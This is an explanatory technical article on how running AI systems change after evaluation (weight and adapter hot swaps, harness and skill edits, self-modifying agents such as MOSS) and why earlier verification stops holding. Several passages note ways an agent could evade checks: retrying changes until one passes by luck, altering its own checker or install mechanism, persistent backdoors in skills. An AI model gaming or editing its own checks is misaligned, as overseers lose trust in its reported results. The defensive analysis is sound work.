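# Code changed in a running AI system and the loss of its verified behaviour

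## What was verified, and what can change while the system runs

An AI system in service consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. Before release, and sometimes afterwards, the operator (the organisation that runs the system for its users) evaluates the system by measuring its behaviour on chosen tasks, including safety tests. The results describe the system as it was when tested, but most systems keep changing. Operators patch code and reword instructions, suppliers replace the models and tools that a system calls over the network, and some agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps by calling tools) rewrite parts of themselves. Much of this happens while the service keeps running under the same name.

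Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, shows how hard such changes can be to trace. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) compared the agent's change log from March to August 2026 with human reviewers' scores for 2,611 recorded interviews. Three times in those months, the firm released changes to the live service that affected the agent's behaviour. After correcting for differences between reviewers, they found that the largest single jump in the scores came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release, and nothing in the log explains it. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether something had reached the service without passing through the code repository, the vendor had updated the model without changing its name, or the interviews themselves had changed.

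### The parts of a running system

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and an adapter is a small additional set of weights that adjusts the model for one purpose. Operators who host their own models can replace both while the server runs. For vLLM, an open-source inference server, the documentation page *LoRA Adapters* describes a request that loads an adapter into the running server, and an option that replaces an old adapter's weights under the same name "without interrupting ongoing inference". vLLM's *Security* page lists another request, update_weights, for the model's own weights. In-place replacement is common in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new weights while the model keeps answering. vLLM's developers advise against loading adapters at runtime in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

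When an operator rents a model, the supplier decides which weights are served under a given name. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes auto-updated aliases for the Gemini models, which always point to the latest stable version, so an application moves to a new model with no change to its own code. A version-specific name gives the operator only limited protection. Zara's models ran under fixed version names, but "a fixed name is not a snapshot", as Zhang and Esposito put it, because the vendor can update what it serves under that name.

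Inference software loads the weights and computes the answers. An operator can change it by upgrading the server or adding a plugin. The developers of vLLM warn that a plugin can silently replace one of the server's built-in functions by using the same address.

The harness is the ordinary code around a model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions: running the loop of model and tool calls, offering tools and skills to the model, assembling the text the model reads, storing memory, shortening the text when it grows too long, dividing work among agents, and enforcing boundaries such as permissions while keeping logs. Engineers change the harness by deploying new code, and some agents edit their own harness without changing the model. The paper cites an experiment in which revising only the harness raised the score of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI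 model, from 29.89% to 76.51% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks. An evaluation report that gave only the model's name would not distinguish the two versions of the system.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the harness places before every conversation. Because it is text, an operator can edit it in a configuration table without changing the program. Zhang and Esposito mention prompt tables outside the repository as one possible source of Zara's unexplained movement.

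Tools are functions, such as a web search or a database query, that the harness runs at the model's request. The model chooses among them based on their descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, the supplier of a tool server can add a tool, reword its description or disable it during a session. In one example from the developer documentation, a single line of code changes a reporting tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it", and the server then sends a notice that its tool list has changed. According to GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, the specification uses the word "SHOULD" for this notice, which in technical standards means that it is recommended but exceptions are allowed. If a supplier rewrites a tool's code without changing its description, the list stays the same and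 the change doesn't call for a notice.

Skills are packages of instructions, code and other resources that an agent loads when a task calls for them. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) treats them as a standard layer of the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either the user or the agent can add, edit or delete files in a skills folder, and the changes take effect in the session already under way.

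Memory holds what the system keeps between sessions, and the system itself makes many of the changes to it. Some developers limit what can change. In *EvoAgent* (2026), the agent's user profile, memory and skills may change, but the system does not modify the weights, the code that assembles the context or the tools' implementations. Even within these limits, editing a skill can do more than add text, because a skill can name plugins that the system attaches when it loads the skill.

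Permissions determine which files and networks the agent may use and which actions it may take, and settings determine how the model generates text. An operator changes both in a configuration file or an administration console, and a user may widen the permissions by approving an action during a session. Monitors are separate programs, often models themselves, that watch inputs, outputs or actions and block some of them. An operator can change a monitor by moving a threshold, or a supplier can update the model inside it. Either change alters which actions get through, even though the main model stays the same.

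### The verified baseline, hot swaps and self-modification

The verified baseline is the exact system that somebody evaluated: its code, weights, prompts, tools, settings and stored state, and the conditions of the test. "Verified" here means tested, not necessarily proved.

The definition covers the whole bundle because the parts interact. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared two versions of the written specification for a revenue-allocation skill, using the same models in two harnesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of version made a difference of 1.2 percentage points in Claude Code and 12.9 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was larger in Claude Code, at 6.3 points, than in Codex, at 0.4. For a second type of skill, two of the three model comparisons were inconclusive, so the size of the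 interaction varies. Still, an operator who had found a revision harmless in one harness could not have assumed it was harmless in the other.

A hot swap replaces a component while keeping the system running or carrying its stored state over to the new version. lispmeister's blog post *Runtime Self-Modification* (2026) contrasts two ways of changing an agent's code. An agent written in TypeScript has to edit its source files, rebuild the program and restart. Erlang was developed for telephone systems, where a restart meant dropped calls, and its runtime can hold two versions of a module at once. Function calls already in progress finish on the old code, and new ones use the new code. A programmer can supply a state transformer, a function that converts each process's stored data into the form the new version expects. A TypeScript agent that restarts and reloads its old memory has also undergone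 a hot swap, because its state has carried over to the new version.

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights. Wei and colleagues count a change as a revision of the harness only if later runs load the revised version. They don't count a log that merely grows or a conversation shortened under fixed rules. Self-modification can happen through a hot swap, as when an agent writes a skill file that takes effect at once, or through an ordinary rebuild and restart.

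### Health checks, evaluations and formal verification

People call a system "verified" or "passing" on the basis of three different procedures. One is a health check, which tests whether the system is up and responding. It is quick enough to run every few seconds but tests little of what the system does. The vLLM server accepts both health requests and requests to update the weights, so an operator could replace the model and still receive a normal reply to a health request. The vLLM documentation on adapters describes a worse case. Operators who serve a mixture of adapter formats must declare the layout of each, and the server does not inspect the file to confirm it. If a declaration is wrong, the server loads the numbers into the wrong places with no error at load time. It then returns garbage, but would still pass a health check that doesn't examine its answers.

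An evaluation checks the system's answers, but only on a sample of tasks and under test conditions. Its result is a statistical estimate of how well the system performs on similar tasks in the configuration tested.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It suits parts with exact rules, such as a limit on spending inside the harness. Nobody has an exact specification of a helpful answer or a fair interview, so those have to be checked by evaluation instead. As lispmeister explains, a supervisor process on Erlang's runtime restarts a module after it crashes, while a proof checker would reject a faulty change before it ran. The supervisor would not catch a module that gives wrong answers without crashing.

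### How an earlier result becomes inaccurate

An evaluation result can stop describing a system for three reasons. The simplest is that the tested part has been replaced. For example, a company tests its customer-service assistant while it calls a Gemini model through an alias. Google then releases a new stable model and the alias moves to it, so the test results no longer describe the model that answers the company's customers.

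*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation that it affects. An operator can often reuse task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence whenever the tested build changes materially. If a provider will not freeze a build or disclose what changed, the paper recommends a narrower or conditional approval. It is hard to know what an update affects. Wei and colleagues point out that changed outputs or shared state can carry a regression (the loss, after a change, of behaviour that was correct before it) beyond the edited module. A change can also improve what its developers were watching and damage something else. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports that one harness revision for the TaoLive digital-avatar agent raised accuracy from 82.40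 to 92.13 but lowered effectiveness to 84.16, with the model held constant. The developers caught the loss because they measured both, and their next revision brought both figures above 92.

Sometimes the operator has installed exactly the parts it intended, but the new code runs with state left by old code. For example, an operator upgrades the model in a coding agent and keeps the file of rules that engineers wrote in response to the old model's mistakes. The new model then works under rules against errors it may never make, and nobody has tested it with those rules.

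*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of such rule files, observes that adding a lesson after an incident takes little effort, but nothing signals when a model upgrade has made it obsolete. It proposes that each rule include the model version that prompted it and a date for retesting. After an upgrade, the harness would rerun the task that originally went wrong, with the rule removed, and archive the rule if the outcome no longer depended on it.

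An operator who withdraws a bad update may restore all the code and still not return the system to its baseline, because memories, retrieval indexes (the searchable stores from which a system fetches documents), learned skills and external files can retain the update's influence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which backdoors in skills persisted after their source was removed. Restoring code from version control is therefore a full rollback only if the system keeps nothing between sessions or the operator also restores the stored state.

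A result can mislead even when the system hasn't changed, if somebody has changed the test or its grader. For example, if a firm adds a stricter reviewer halfway through a year of evaluations, the average score may stop rising even though the agent is still improving.

This happened with Zara. The reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations below his colleague on the combined index. Zhang and Esposito found almost no monthly trend in the raw scores (0.002 standard deviations), but a clear rise of 0.102 after adjusting for who did the scoring. They could make this adjustment only because both reviewers had scored the same batches. The same problem arises when models grade other models. Zhang and Esposito write that "a judge version is a rater", so upgrading the grading model amounts to changing the reviewer.

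An AI system may also write part of a checking procedure. Claude Code has a command, /verify, that builds and runs a user's application to check it. If no recipe has been recorded, it saves the steps that worked as a skill file, and Anthropic states that a file saved at the root of the code repository replaces the built-in procedure. This is useful because the built-in procedure cannot cover every application, but earlier and later passes may then rest on different steps. The TaoLive developers likewise built their evaluation judge as an editable agent. Wei and colleagues' definition is stricter. It allows an agent to revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but never the final assessment or the records that determine the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations in which testers also track versions of the test and name in advance the events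 that would require reconsidering it.

### Drift in the system and drift in its inputs

Engineers use "drift" both for changes in a system and for changes in what people send to it. Behavioural drift is a difference between the system's current behaviour and that of the verified baseline. Input drift is a change in the users or their tasks, and it can change a system's scores even if no part of the system has changed. Rolling back a patch will not reverse input drift, which may also leave the original test no longer covering what people ask the system to do.

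Zara's inputs changed. Zhang and Esposito report that software roles rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May 2026, and that referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The scored recordings included no information about the job or the candidate, so there was no way to subtract the effect of these changes from the scores. An operator who has kept the baseline can remove the change in users from the comparison by giving the same stored tasks to the old and current systems and having the same grader score both.

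Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long a reading of Zara stayed useful, counting all movement that the change log did not explain. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could not have told whether Zara had changed as much as it did in its biggest release. The estimate is loose, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks, because it rests on 14 batches of interviews and depends mostly on one sudden step. An agent with dated model versions and fully logged settings would probably stay stable for longer. The evidence on how to detect such changes covers, in order, proofs and exhaustive tests of updates to ordinary programs, experiments on self-changing agents, comparisons of deployed models, incident reports, and hashes and signed reports of what a machine has loaded.

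## Proofs and exhaustive tests of updating a running program

Two versions of a program can each work correctly and still fail when an operator replaces one with the other while it is running. Programmers call this kind of replacement dynamic software updating. Researchers have studied it for more than thirty years, mostly with servers that would lose open connections or data in memory if restarted. Their proofs and tests concern ordinary programs, but the faults they found also arise when an operator swaps parts of a running AI system.

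### Code, state and the state transformer

A running program consists of code, P, and state, s. The state includes the data in memory and the point that execution has reached. An update supplies new code, P′, and a state transformer, T. The update replaces (P, s) with (P′, T(s)), and the program continues from the new state.

Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, call an execution hybrid when the old program produces the first part and the new program produces the rest. Their state transformer converts only the program's internal state. It does not change files or settings outside the program, and it cannot undo messages that the old version has already sent.

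*Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, 2012) gives the example of a thermostat server that stores its target temperature in Fahrenheit. A new version stores it in Celsius, so the programmer writes a transformer that subtracts 32 and divides by 1.8, converting a stored 68 to 20. If the programmer forgot the transformer, the new code would read the old value as 68 °C, even though the new code has no errors.

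The point of execution is harder to handle than the data. Many updating systems, including Erlang, let functions already in progress finish running their old code, so old and new functions can work on the same request.

### A wrong count from two correct versions

In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues (2012) illustrate the danger with a small web server. For each request, its main loop calls the function parse, which interprets the request, and then get_file, which writes to a log and fetches the file. The server also counts requests. The old version adds one to the count in parse, while the new version does so in get_file, just before writing the log entry, so either version counts every request once.

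Suppose the count is 41 when a request arrives. The old parse raises it to 42. The operator's update takes effect before the next call, so the server runs the new get_file, which raises the count to 43 and logs the wrong number. A rollback at the same point leaves the request uncounted, because neither the new parse nor the old get_file raises the count.

A state transformer cannot easily repair this. The count is a whole number in both versions, so it needs no conversion. A transformer that always subtracted one would correct the count for this request but make it wrong if the swap happened between requests. The programmer therefore has to control when the swap happens.

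### Three rules for choosing the moment

Activeness safety forbids an update while any function it changes is running or waiting for another function to return. Ksplice, a commercial system for patching the Linux kernel, uses this rule. In the web server, the rule prevents an update while parse is running. Between parse and get_file, however, only the main function is running. The update does not change that function, so the rule permits an update at that point, which causes the wrong count.

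Con-freeness is a looser rule that lets an update change a running function as long as the old code still to be executed won't use anything whose type has changed. A type describes the form of a piece of data or the arguments that a function accepts. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a function that is about to read the second field of a record when an update reduces the record to one field. The new version of the function expects one field, but the old version is still running and would try to read the missing one. Con-freeness forbids the update at that moment, but would permit it if the old function only had to pass the record along without reading it.

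Stoyle and colleagues proved that con-freeness prevents type errors of this kind, but the proof does not cover faults that cause no type error. In their own survey of 47 releases of the file server vsftpd, the remote-login server OpenSSH and the routing program Zebra, programmers changed the body of a function 3,326 times and its type 219 times, summed over the three programs. The change to the web server's count also leaves the type the same, so con-freeness permits the faulty swap too.

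The remaining approach is for a programmer to pick the update points by hand. The usual choice is the start of the loop that handles requests, after one request finishes and before the next begins. In the web server, this makes both function calls for a request run in the same version.

### Trying the swap at every moment

To compare the rules, Hayden, Smith and colleagues built 25 updates from successive releases of three servers: ten for OpenSSH, eight for vsftpd and seven for ngIRCd, a chat server. They used OpenSSH's own test suite and wrote 27 tests for vsftpd and 34 for ngIRCd. Their software marked a point for a possible swap before every function call, and they counted each time a test reached one of these points as a separate moment. A run failed if the test reported an error, the server stopped unexpectedly or the run exceeded its time limit.

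This produced about 14.2 million combinations of test, update and moment, many of them duplicates. If an update leaves a function unchanged, applying the update just before a call to that function has the same effect as applying it just after, provided that in between the program uses nothing the update changes. The researchers proved that their method of finding such duplicates was correct, then ran one case from each group and used its result for the others. This removed 95% of the runs for OpenSSH, 96% for vsftpd and 87% for ngIRCd. The OpenSSH tests still took about 600 hours of processor time.

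The table adds up the counts they published for each update. The percentages are calculated from those totals.

| Timing rule | Swaps permitted | Failures | Failures among permitted swaps | Share of all safe moments permitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14,212,988 | 1,872,485 | 13.2% | 100% |
| Con-freeness | 5,131,098 | 49,075 | 0.96% | 41% |
| Activeness safety | 2,949,128 | 495 | 0.017% | 24% |
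| Hand-picked points | 11,360 | 0 | 0% | 0.09% |

The paper's text gives higher shares of safe moments, which do not agree with its own counts: 68% for con-freeness, 59% for activeness safety and 0.14% for hand-picked points. A breakdown in Hayden's dissertation probably explains the 59%. Its rows for moments that both rules permit and moments that neither permits appear to be swapped. Switching them back makes the activeness safety totals match the published counts and lowers the share to 24%.

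The paper also reports failure rates of 0.34% for con-freeness and 0.003% for activeness safety, but these are percentages of all 14.2 million moments, including those at which the rule would have blocked the update. An operator needs the failure rate among permitted updates, which for con-freeness was about one in 105.

The risk depended heavily on the update. With no rule on when to apply an update, the OpenSSH update from version 3.7.1p2 to 3.8p1 failed at 73% of the moments tested, while the one from 4.0p1 to 4.1p1 failed at three of 973,364. Updates that changed no types or function arguments caused almost no failures in these tests. Type errors were the most common cause of the failures the researchers examined by hand.

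The failures that con-freeness allowed were similar to the wrong count. In one vsftpd update, the programmers moved the line that confirms a completed upload from an inner function to the outer function that calls it. If the swap happened after the outer function started but before it called the inner one, the old outer function called the new inner function. Neither contained the line, so the client waited for a confirmation until the transfer timed out. Activeness safety blocked this swap because the outer function had changed and was still running.

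Activeness safety would have blocked all 25 updates, because each one changed the main function, which runs for as long as the server does. To make updates possible, the researchers treated the servers' startup code as if it had been moved into separate functions that finish before the main loop begins. In OpenSSH, this allowed an update that skipped the new version's initialisation step, and the server crashed.

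Another OpenSSH failure involved data outside the server. The old version sent the client a packet that the client would later send back. The new version expected extra fields in that packet and could not read the old format. Activeness safety allowed the update because no changed function was running while the client held the packet. The server's state transformer could not convert the packet because it was on the client's machine.

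The absence of failures in 11,360 swaps at hand-picked points could be luck, since activeness safety's failure rate would produce only about two failures in that many swaps. Hayden's breakdown of failures by phase of execution is better evidence. Under activeness safety, every failure fell outside the servers' main loops. Under con-freeness, the only failures inside a loop were in the one that handles vsftpd's commands. The start of a loop is a sound choice mainly because no request is half finished there.

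Updates usually waited only briefly for the next hand-picked update point, because most passes through the loops took less than a millisecond. The longest delays came from OpenSSH tests that deliberately paused for three seconds. A large download could delay an update for much longer, but the programmer could add an update point inside the download loop.

The tests covered every moment when an update could happen, but not everything the servers do. They executed about 45% of OpenSSH's lines and between 53% and 61% of the other servers'. The researchers used only tests that both versions should pass, which excluded features that an update added or removed. The tests checked replies, return codes and downloaded files, so they could have missed an error that appeared only in a server's log, such as the wrong count. All three programs were single-threaded, so each process did one thing at a time.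 A server that handles many requests at once in one process may never reach a moment when all of them are finished.

### What makes an update correct

A test or proof needs a definition of success. The earliest proposal requires the updated program's externally observable behaviour to match the old program's exactly. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) attributes this definition to Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee. It credits Toby Bloom and Mark Day with the objection that the definition rules out fixing a bug or adding a feature, which are the usual reasons for an update.

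Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, proposed a definition now known as reachability, under which an update is valid if the patched program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached from a fresh start. This definition allows an update to change the program's behaviour. They also proved that validity is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and update. This is because a program may have to finish an arbitrary calculation before it can reach any state of the new version. Deciding whether the update is valid would then require deciding whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

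Because the validity of an update is undecidable in general, an automatic checker that never accepts an invalid update must fail to accept some valid ones, though a particular update can still be proved valid. Gupta and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for an update to be valid in programs written in a procedural language. According to Hayden, Smith and colleagues, these conditions apply only when the update adds functionality and the program avoids pointers and complex data types, which excludes most servers written in C.

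Reachability can also give the wrong result. Version 1.1.2 of vsftpd introduced a limit on the number of connections from one computer. Suppose the limit is five and a computer already has eight connections open when the operator installs the update. Users would expect their connections to survive. But if all eight stay open indefinitely, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached on its own, so the update fails the reachability test. An update that cut off every connection would pass, even though it would defeat the purpose of keeping the server running.

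Shen and Bazzi base their definition on the people and programs that use the server, who may not know that it has changed. The definition requires the new version to accept every input the old one accepted and, apart from bug fixes, to answer those inputs in the same way. The new version may also accept new inputs. In a study of real programs, they identified several classes of change that meet the definition, such as adding an option or improving a prompt message. These classes made up an average of 32% of the changes they examined.

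Bug fixes are hard to fit into this definition because the correct answer differs from the old one. An update can fix a crashing bug before the input that triggers it arrives, but if the old program has already sent a wrong answer, the hybrid execution contains that answer whatever the new version does next.

Hayden, Magill and colleagues concluded that no general definition would work and that programmers should state what each update must preserve. They call such a statement a client-oriented specification. It resembles a test written from the user's side but leaves some values open. For a database, it might require that after a client stores any value under any key, looking up that key returns the stored value, even if an update and other operations that do not overwrite the value happen in between.

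Some of these specifications describe behaviour that both versions share, some describe a feature that works only after the update, and others cover a changed interface. For example, if the new database divides its keys into named groups, the specification can require that old entries appear in a default group. For the vsftpd update, the programmer can state explicitly whether existing connections should survive.

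To check a specification, the researchers combine both versions into a single merged program, which works as follows:

- It contains the old and new code for each function, and a flag that records whether the update has happened.
- At each permitted update point, it may either continue or set the flag and run the state transformer. A checking tool has to consider both choices.
- Calls from the old code go to the old version of a function before the update and to the new version afterwards. The new code always calls new versions.

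They proved that the merged program can violate a specification if and only if the real program can violate it when updated at one of those points. Existing tools for checking ordinary programs can therefore check an update too.

Such a check can find a problem with the thermostat update. A specification might require that a client who sets a temperature reads the same number back. The merged program includes the case in which a client sets 68, the update converts it to 20, and the client then reads 20. This violates the specification even though the transformer converted the temperature correctly. The programmer must decide whether to give Fahrenheit to clients who still expect it or change the specification to allow for the new units.

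The researchers applied the method to two small programs of their own and to six updates of Redis, a widely used database of about 12,000 lines of code. Four of the Redis updates needed state transformers. The researchers used two tools: Otter, which explores a program's possible paths with symbols in place of particular values, and Thor, which tries to prove that a property always holds. Otter checked all their specifications and caught every mistake they deliberately introduced by removing or damaging the Redis transformers. Thor found an error they had accidentally made in a transformer for one of the small programs. On average, checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version.

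These checks guarantee less than the word "verified" may suggest. Redis was too large for Thor to handle. To keep the checks manageable in Otter, the researchers limited how many operations could come between a client's actions, sometimes to one. The specifications also called the server's functions directly, so they did not test its main loop or network code. Any such tool checks only the properties that somebody has written down.

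### Replacing weights during a request

An AI server can produce the same kind of mixed execution as the small web server. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token already in the text, each attention layer (a part of the model that relates tokens to one another) computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. If y is the layer's internal representation of a token, the key is Ky and the value is Vy, where K and V are tables of weights. The server stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

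To produce the next token, the layer computes a query, Qx, from the representation of the latest token, x, using a third table of weights. It compares the query with every stored key and combines the stored values according to how well their keys match.

Suppose an operator installs new weights, Q′, K′ and V′, halfway through an answer and keeps the cache. The new model compares its query, Q′x, with the old keys, Ky, and combines values computed with V. The old representation y also depends on the old weights in all the layers below. Neither model was trained to use Q′ with K. The rest of the answer may be fluent and may differ little from what the new model would have written, but it comes from a combination that nobody evaluated, even if somebody tested both models thoroughly.

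The automatic timing rules would not prevent this. No model computation is in progress between two tokens, so activeness safety would permit the swap. The new tables usually have the same dimensions as the old ones, so there would be no type change for con-freeness to detect. The model would still answer a health check. The same problem arises when vLLM replaces an adapter in place, if the adapter alters these computations. The operator needs to know which weights and cached values produced each part of an answer.

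The safest arrangement is for the server to stop admitting requests to the old model, let those in progress finish, and send new requests to the new model. This corresponds to updating at the hand-picked point at the start of a loop. The servers in the 2012 tests usually waited less than a millisecond, but a language model can take minutes to finish a long answer. If the server has enough memory, the operator can avoid the wait by keeping both sets of weights loaded until the old requests finish, much as Erlang keeps two versions of a module.

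Alternatively, the server can discard the cache and have the new model recompute it from the text written so far. The recomputation acts as a state transformer. Every later token comes from the new model and a cache that matches it, although the old model wrote the beginning of the answer. The server could also let the new model continue with the old cache, which is fastest. A developer may have reason to accept this mixture during a training run, because successive versions tend to differ only slightly. A supplier replacing one released model with the next has less reason to expect a small effect and would need to measure it.

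Many servers cache the keys and values computed from a system prompt to avoid processing the same prompt for every request. Even if the operator waits for current requests to finish before swapping the model, the next request could reuse keys and values that the old model computed. The operator has to clear the cache or label each entry with the version of the weights that produced it, so that the server never reuses an entry from another version.

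Some state will outlast any of these measures. A chat application may store the conversation on the user's device and send it back with every message, including answers and tool calls that the old model wrote. As with the packet in OpenSSH, the server's state transformer cannot change data held by the client. MOSS, an agent system that replaces its own code while keeping each user's state, also has to run new code on state that its old code produced.

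An operator could test weight swaps the way Hayden, Smith and colleagues tested server updates, by repeating a stored request and swapping the weights after a different token each time. They could skip most runs because a typical update left most functions unchanged. The operator could not take this shortcut, because new weights affect the computation of every token, so a 500-token answer has about 500 different moments to test. The operator would also have to fix the random choices the model makes and decide which differences between answers count as failures.

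### Guarantees for agents that change themselves

Most programs have no written specification, so in practice "the program is its own specification", as Shen and Bazzi put it. The old version's behaviour is a poor standard for a language model, because there is little point in replacing a model with one that gives exactly the same answers. A proof can still cover the harness, where the rules are exact, if it makes no assumption about what the model will write.

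Hayden, Magill and colleagues use a question mark in a specification for a value that is left open, and the checking tool must allow for every value it could take. An engineer can treat the model's output in the same way. Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 and the harness checks each payment against the total so far. The engineer would then prove that the total never exceeds $100, whatever payments the model requests.

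A hot swap can let the agent exceed this limit even if both versions enforce it. Suppose the old harness records $80 of spending as 80, and the new one counts in cents. If the state transformer does not multiply the total by 100, the new harness treats it as 80 cents and lets the agent spend another $99.20, making $179.20 in all. Tests that start the new harness fresh would miss the error, but a check of the merged program would catch it because it includes runs in which the agent spends some of the money before the update.

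The same reasoning extends to an agent that rewrites its own harness many times. If a property I holds at the start, the current code preserves it, and every accepted change comes with a proof that its transformer and new code also preserve it, then I holds after any number of changes. This conclusion depends on the agent being unable to alter I, the proof checker or the mechanism that installs changes. The result of Gupta and colleagues suggests that a checker that never accepts a bad change will also reject some good ones. The proof would not establish whether the agent's payments were sensible.

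For qualities that only an evaluation can check, such as helpfulness, an operator can set a statistical limit on the chance of accepting a bad change. Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to this because they usually assume that the number of test tasks was fixed in advance, whereas an operator may look at the results after every task and stop when they look good. A self-modifying agent can also keep proposing changes until one passes by luck. If an agent proposed 20 unacceptable changes and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%.

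Anytime-valid tests let the operator stop testing at any point. Suppose a failure rate of 5% or more is unacceptable. A new version starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. If the rate is higher, the score tends to fall. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an unacceptable version ever reaches a score of 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the operator checks. A version that makes no mistakes reaches 20 after 73 tasks, and a single failure adds about 39 more.

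To cover a whole series of changes, the operator can divide the permitted 5% risk among them, allowing 2.5% for the first proposal and halving the allowance for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many changes the agent proposes. The required score doubles with each proposal, so a version that fails no tasks must complete 90 if it is proposed first and 241 if it is proposed tenth.

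These figures assume that the test tasks are independent, that they represent the work the agent will do, and that the agent could not tailor its change to them. The guarantee can therefore lapse when the work changes, without any further change to the code. For example, Zara's mix of applicants changed between April and August, so a limit calculated from April's interviews might not have held for August's.

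## Health checks and regression tests when an agent replaces its own code

Agents that rewrite their own code seldom come with proofs of correctness, so their developers rely on tests. These tests may check that the new version is running, repeat the task that failed, or repeat tasks that previously succeeded. Each test catches different failures, so a system that omits one can replace its verified version with a worse one and still report success.

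The method began with coding agents, which can edit themselves because they are also programs. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) introduced SICA, an agent that edits its whole Python codebase to improve its benchmark scores, speed and cost. SICA keeps its code changes for later runs, so the quality of each version affects the quality of the next round of edits, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of self-modified agents and chooses among them by benchmark score. Both were small experimental programs with no live users or stored conversations to protect.

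### How MOSS replaces its own code

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that serves people through Slack, Discord and other channels and stores their conversations, memories and credentials. They wanted to repair faults that a change of prompt cannot reach. If the harness sends a message to the wrong place or runs its steps in the wrong order, somebody has to change the code. MOSS does this in seven steps:

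1. A scheduled job scans recent conversations for weak answers and collects them in a batch, which closes at eight by default. The agent can also start a scan when a user complains.
2. MOSS scores the original transcripts on four to seven points per task, rating each one strong, adequate, weak or missing. It uses the same points for every later comparison.
3. An external coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, diagnoses the fault, plans a repair, reviews the plan, writes the code and reviews the result. MOSS starts it afresh for each stage.
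4. MOSS builds a container image, a package holding the patched program and everything it needs to run. It starts several temporary containers from the image, and the agent in each one attempts the failed tasks several times. These trial containers have no access to the live system's user data.
5. The coding agent scores the new transcripts. A final stage then decides whether the repair is finished, needs another round, or is impossible with the current model or harness.
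6. When a repair is finished, MOSS notifies the user in the chat. The user can read the plan, the code changes and the scores before approving the swap.
7. A supervisor program outside the container restarts OpenClaw from the new image and attaches the user's stored data unchanged.

If the scores stop improving for several rounds, MOSS ends the search and treats its best version so far as finished, even though that version may not have fixed the batch. The user therefore needs to read the scores as well as the notice that the repair is finished.

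MOSS ends with a hot swap but doesn't convert the stored data, so a patch that changes how OpenClaw stores memories must also be able to read the old format.

### Four health checks in 90 seconds

After the restart, the supervisor runs four checks on the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. One confirms that the container is running, and another that its heartbeat (a regular signal that the program is active) is no more than 30 seconds old. The other two are status commands that query OpenClaw. If all four checks pass three times in a row, the supervisor commits the swap. Otherwise it restores the last image known to work. It keeps its record of that image separate from the swap request, so an outdated request cannot make it restore the wrong version.

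A new version can therefore become permanent about ten seconds after its first successful check. None of the four checks involves running the agent on a task or examining an answer. Before its repair, OpenClaw sometimes attached the wrong customer's name to a support ticket, and a version with that fault could pass all four checks.

Cai and colleagues say that rollback is mandatory because the trial containers lack the live system's user data and traffic, so a version that passes its trials can still do worse in service. This is a good reason to keep the old image, but only a failed health check triggers automatic rollback. If the new version gives worse answers without crashing, the supervisor commits it, and a person has to notice the problem. Restoring the old image also leaves in place anything the new version has written to the user's stored data.

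### A gain measured on the tasks under repair

Cai and colleagues tested the whole process by giving MOSS four tasks from claw-eval, a benchmark for agents, with DeepSeek V3.2 as OpenClaw's model. The tasks were two kinds of audit, each in Chinese and English. In one, the agent had to list urgent support tickets and work out which had missed their deadlines. In the other, it had to trace failed restocking jobs to the broken connection and the products running short. The scores are averages of three attempts on a scale from 0 to 1.

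| Task | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support tickets, Chinese | 0.327 | 0.533 |
| Support tickets, English | 0.253 | 0.545 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.221 | 0.457 |
| Restocking, English | 0.209 | 0.905 |
| Mean | 0.253 | 0.610 |

The benchmark's own grader produced these figures, and MOSS did not use that grader to decide when the repair was finished. The rise from 0.25 to 0.61 is therefore more than a self-assessment. But MOSS was tested on the same four tasks it was trying to repair, so the result shows that it can improve the cases it tries to fix and gives no evidence about any others.

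Almost half of the average gain came from the English restocking task, the only one whose average passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75. The Chinese version involves the same work but reached only 0.457. Either the repair works better in English or three attempts are too few to measure it well.

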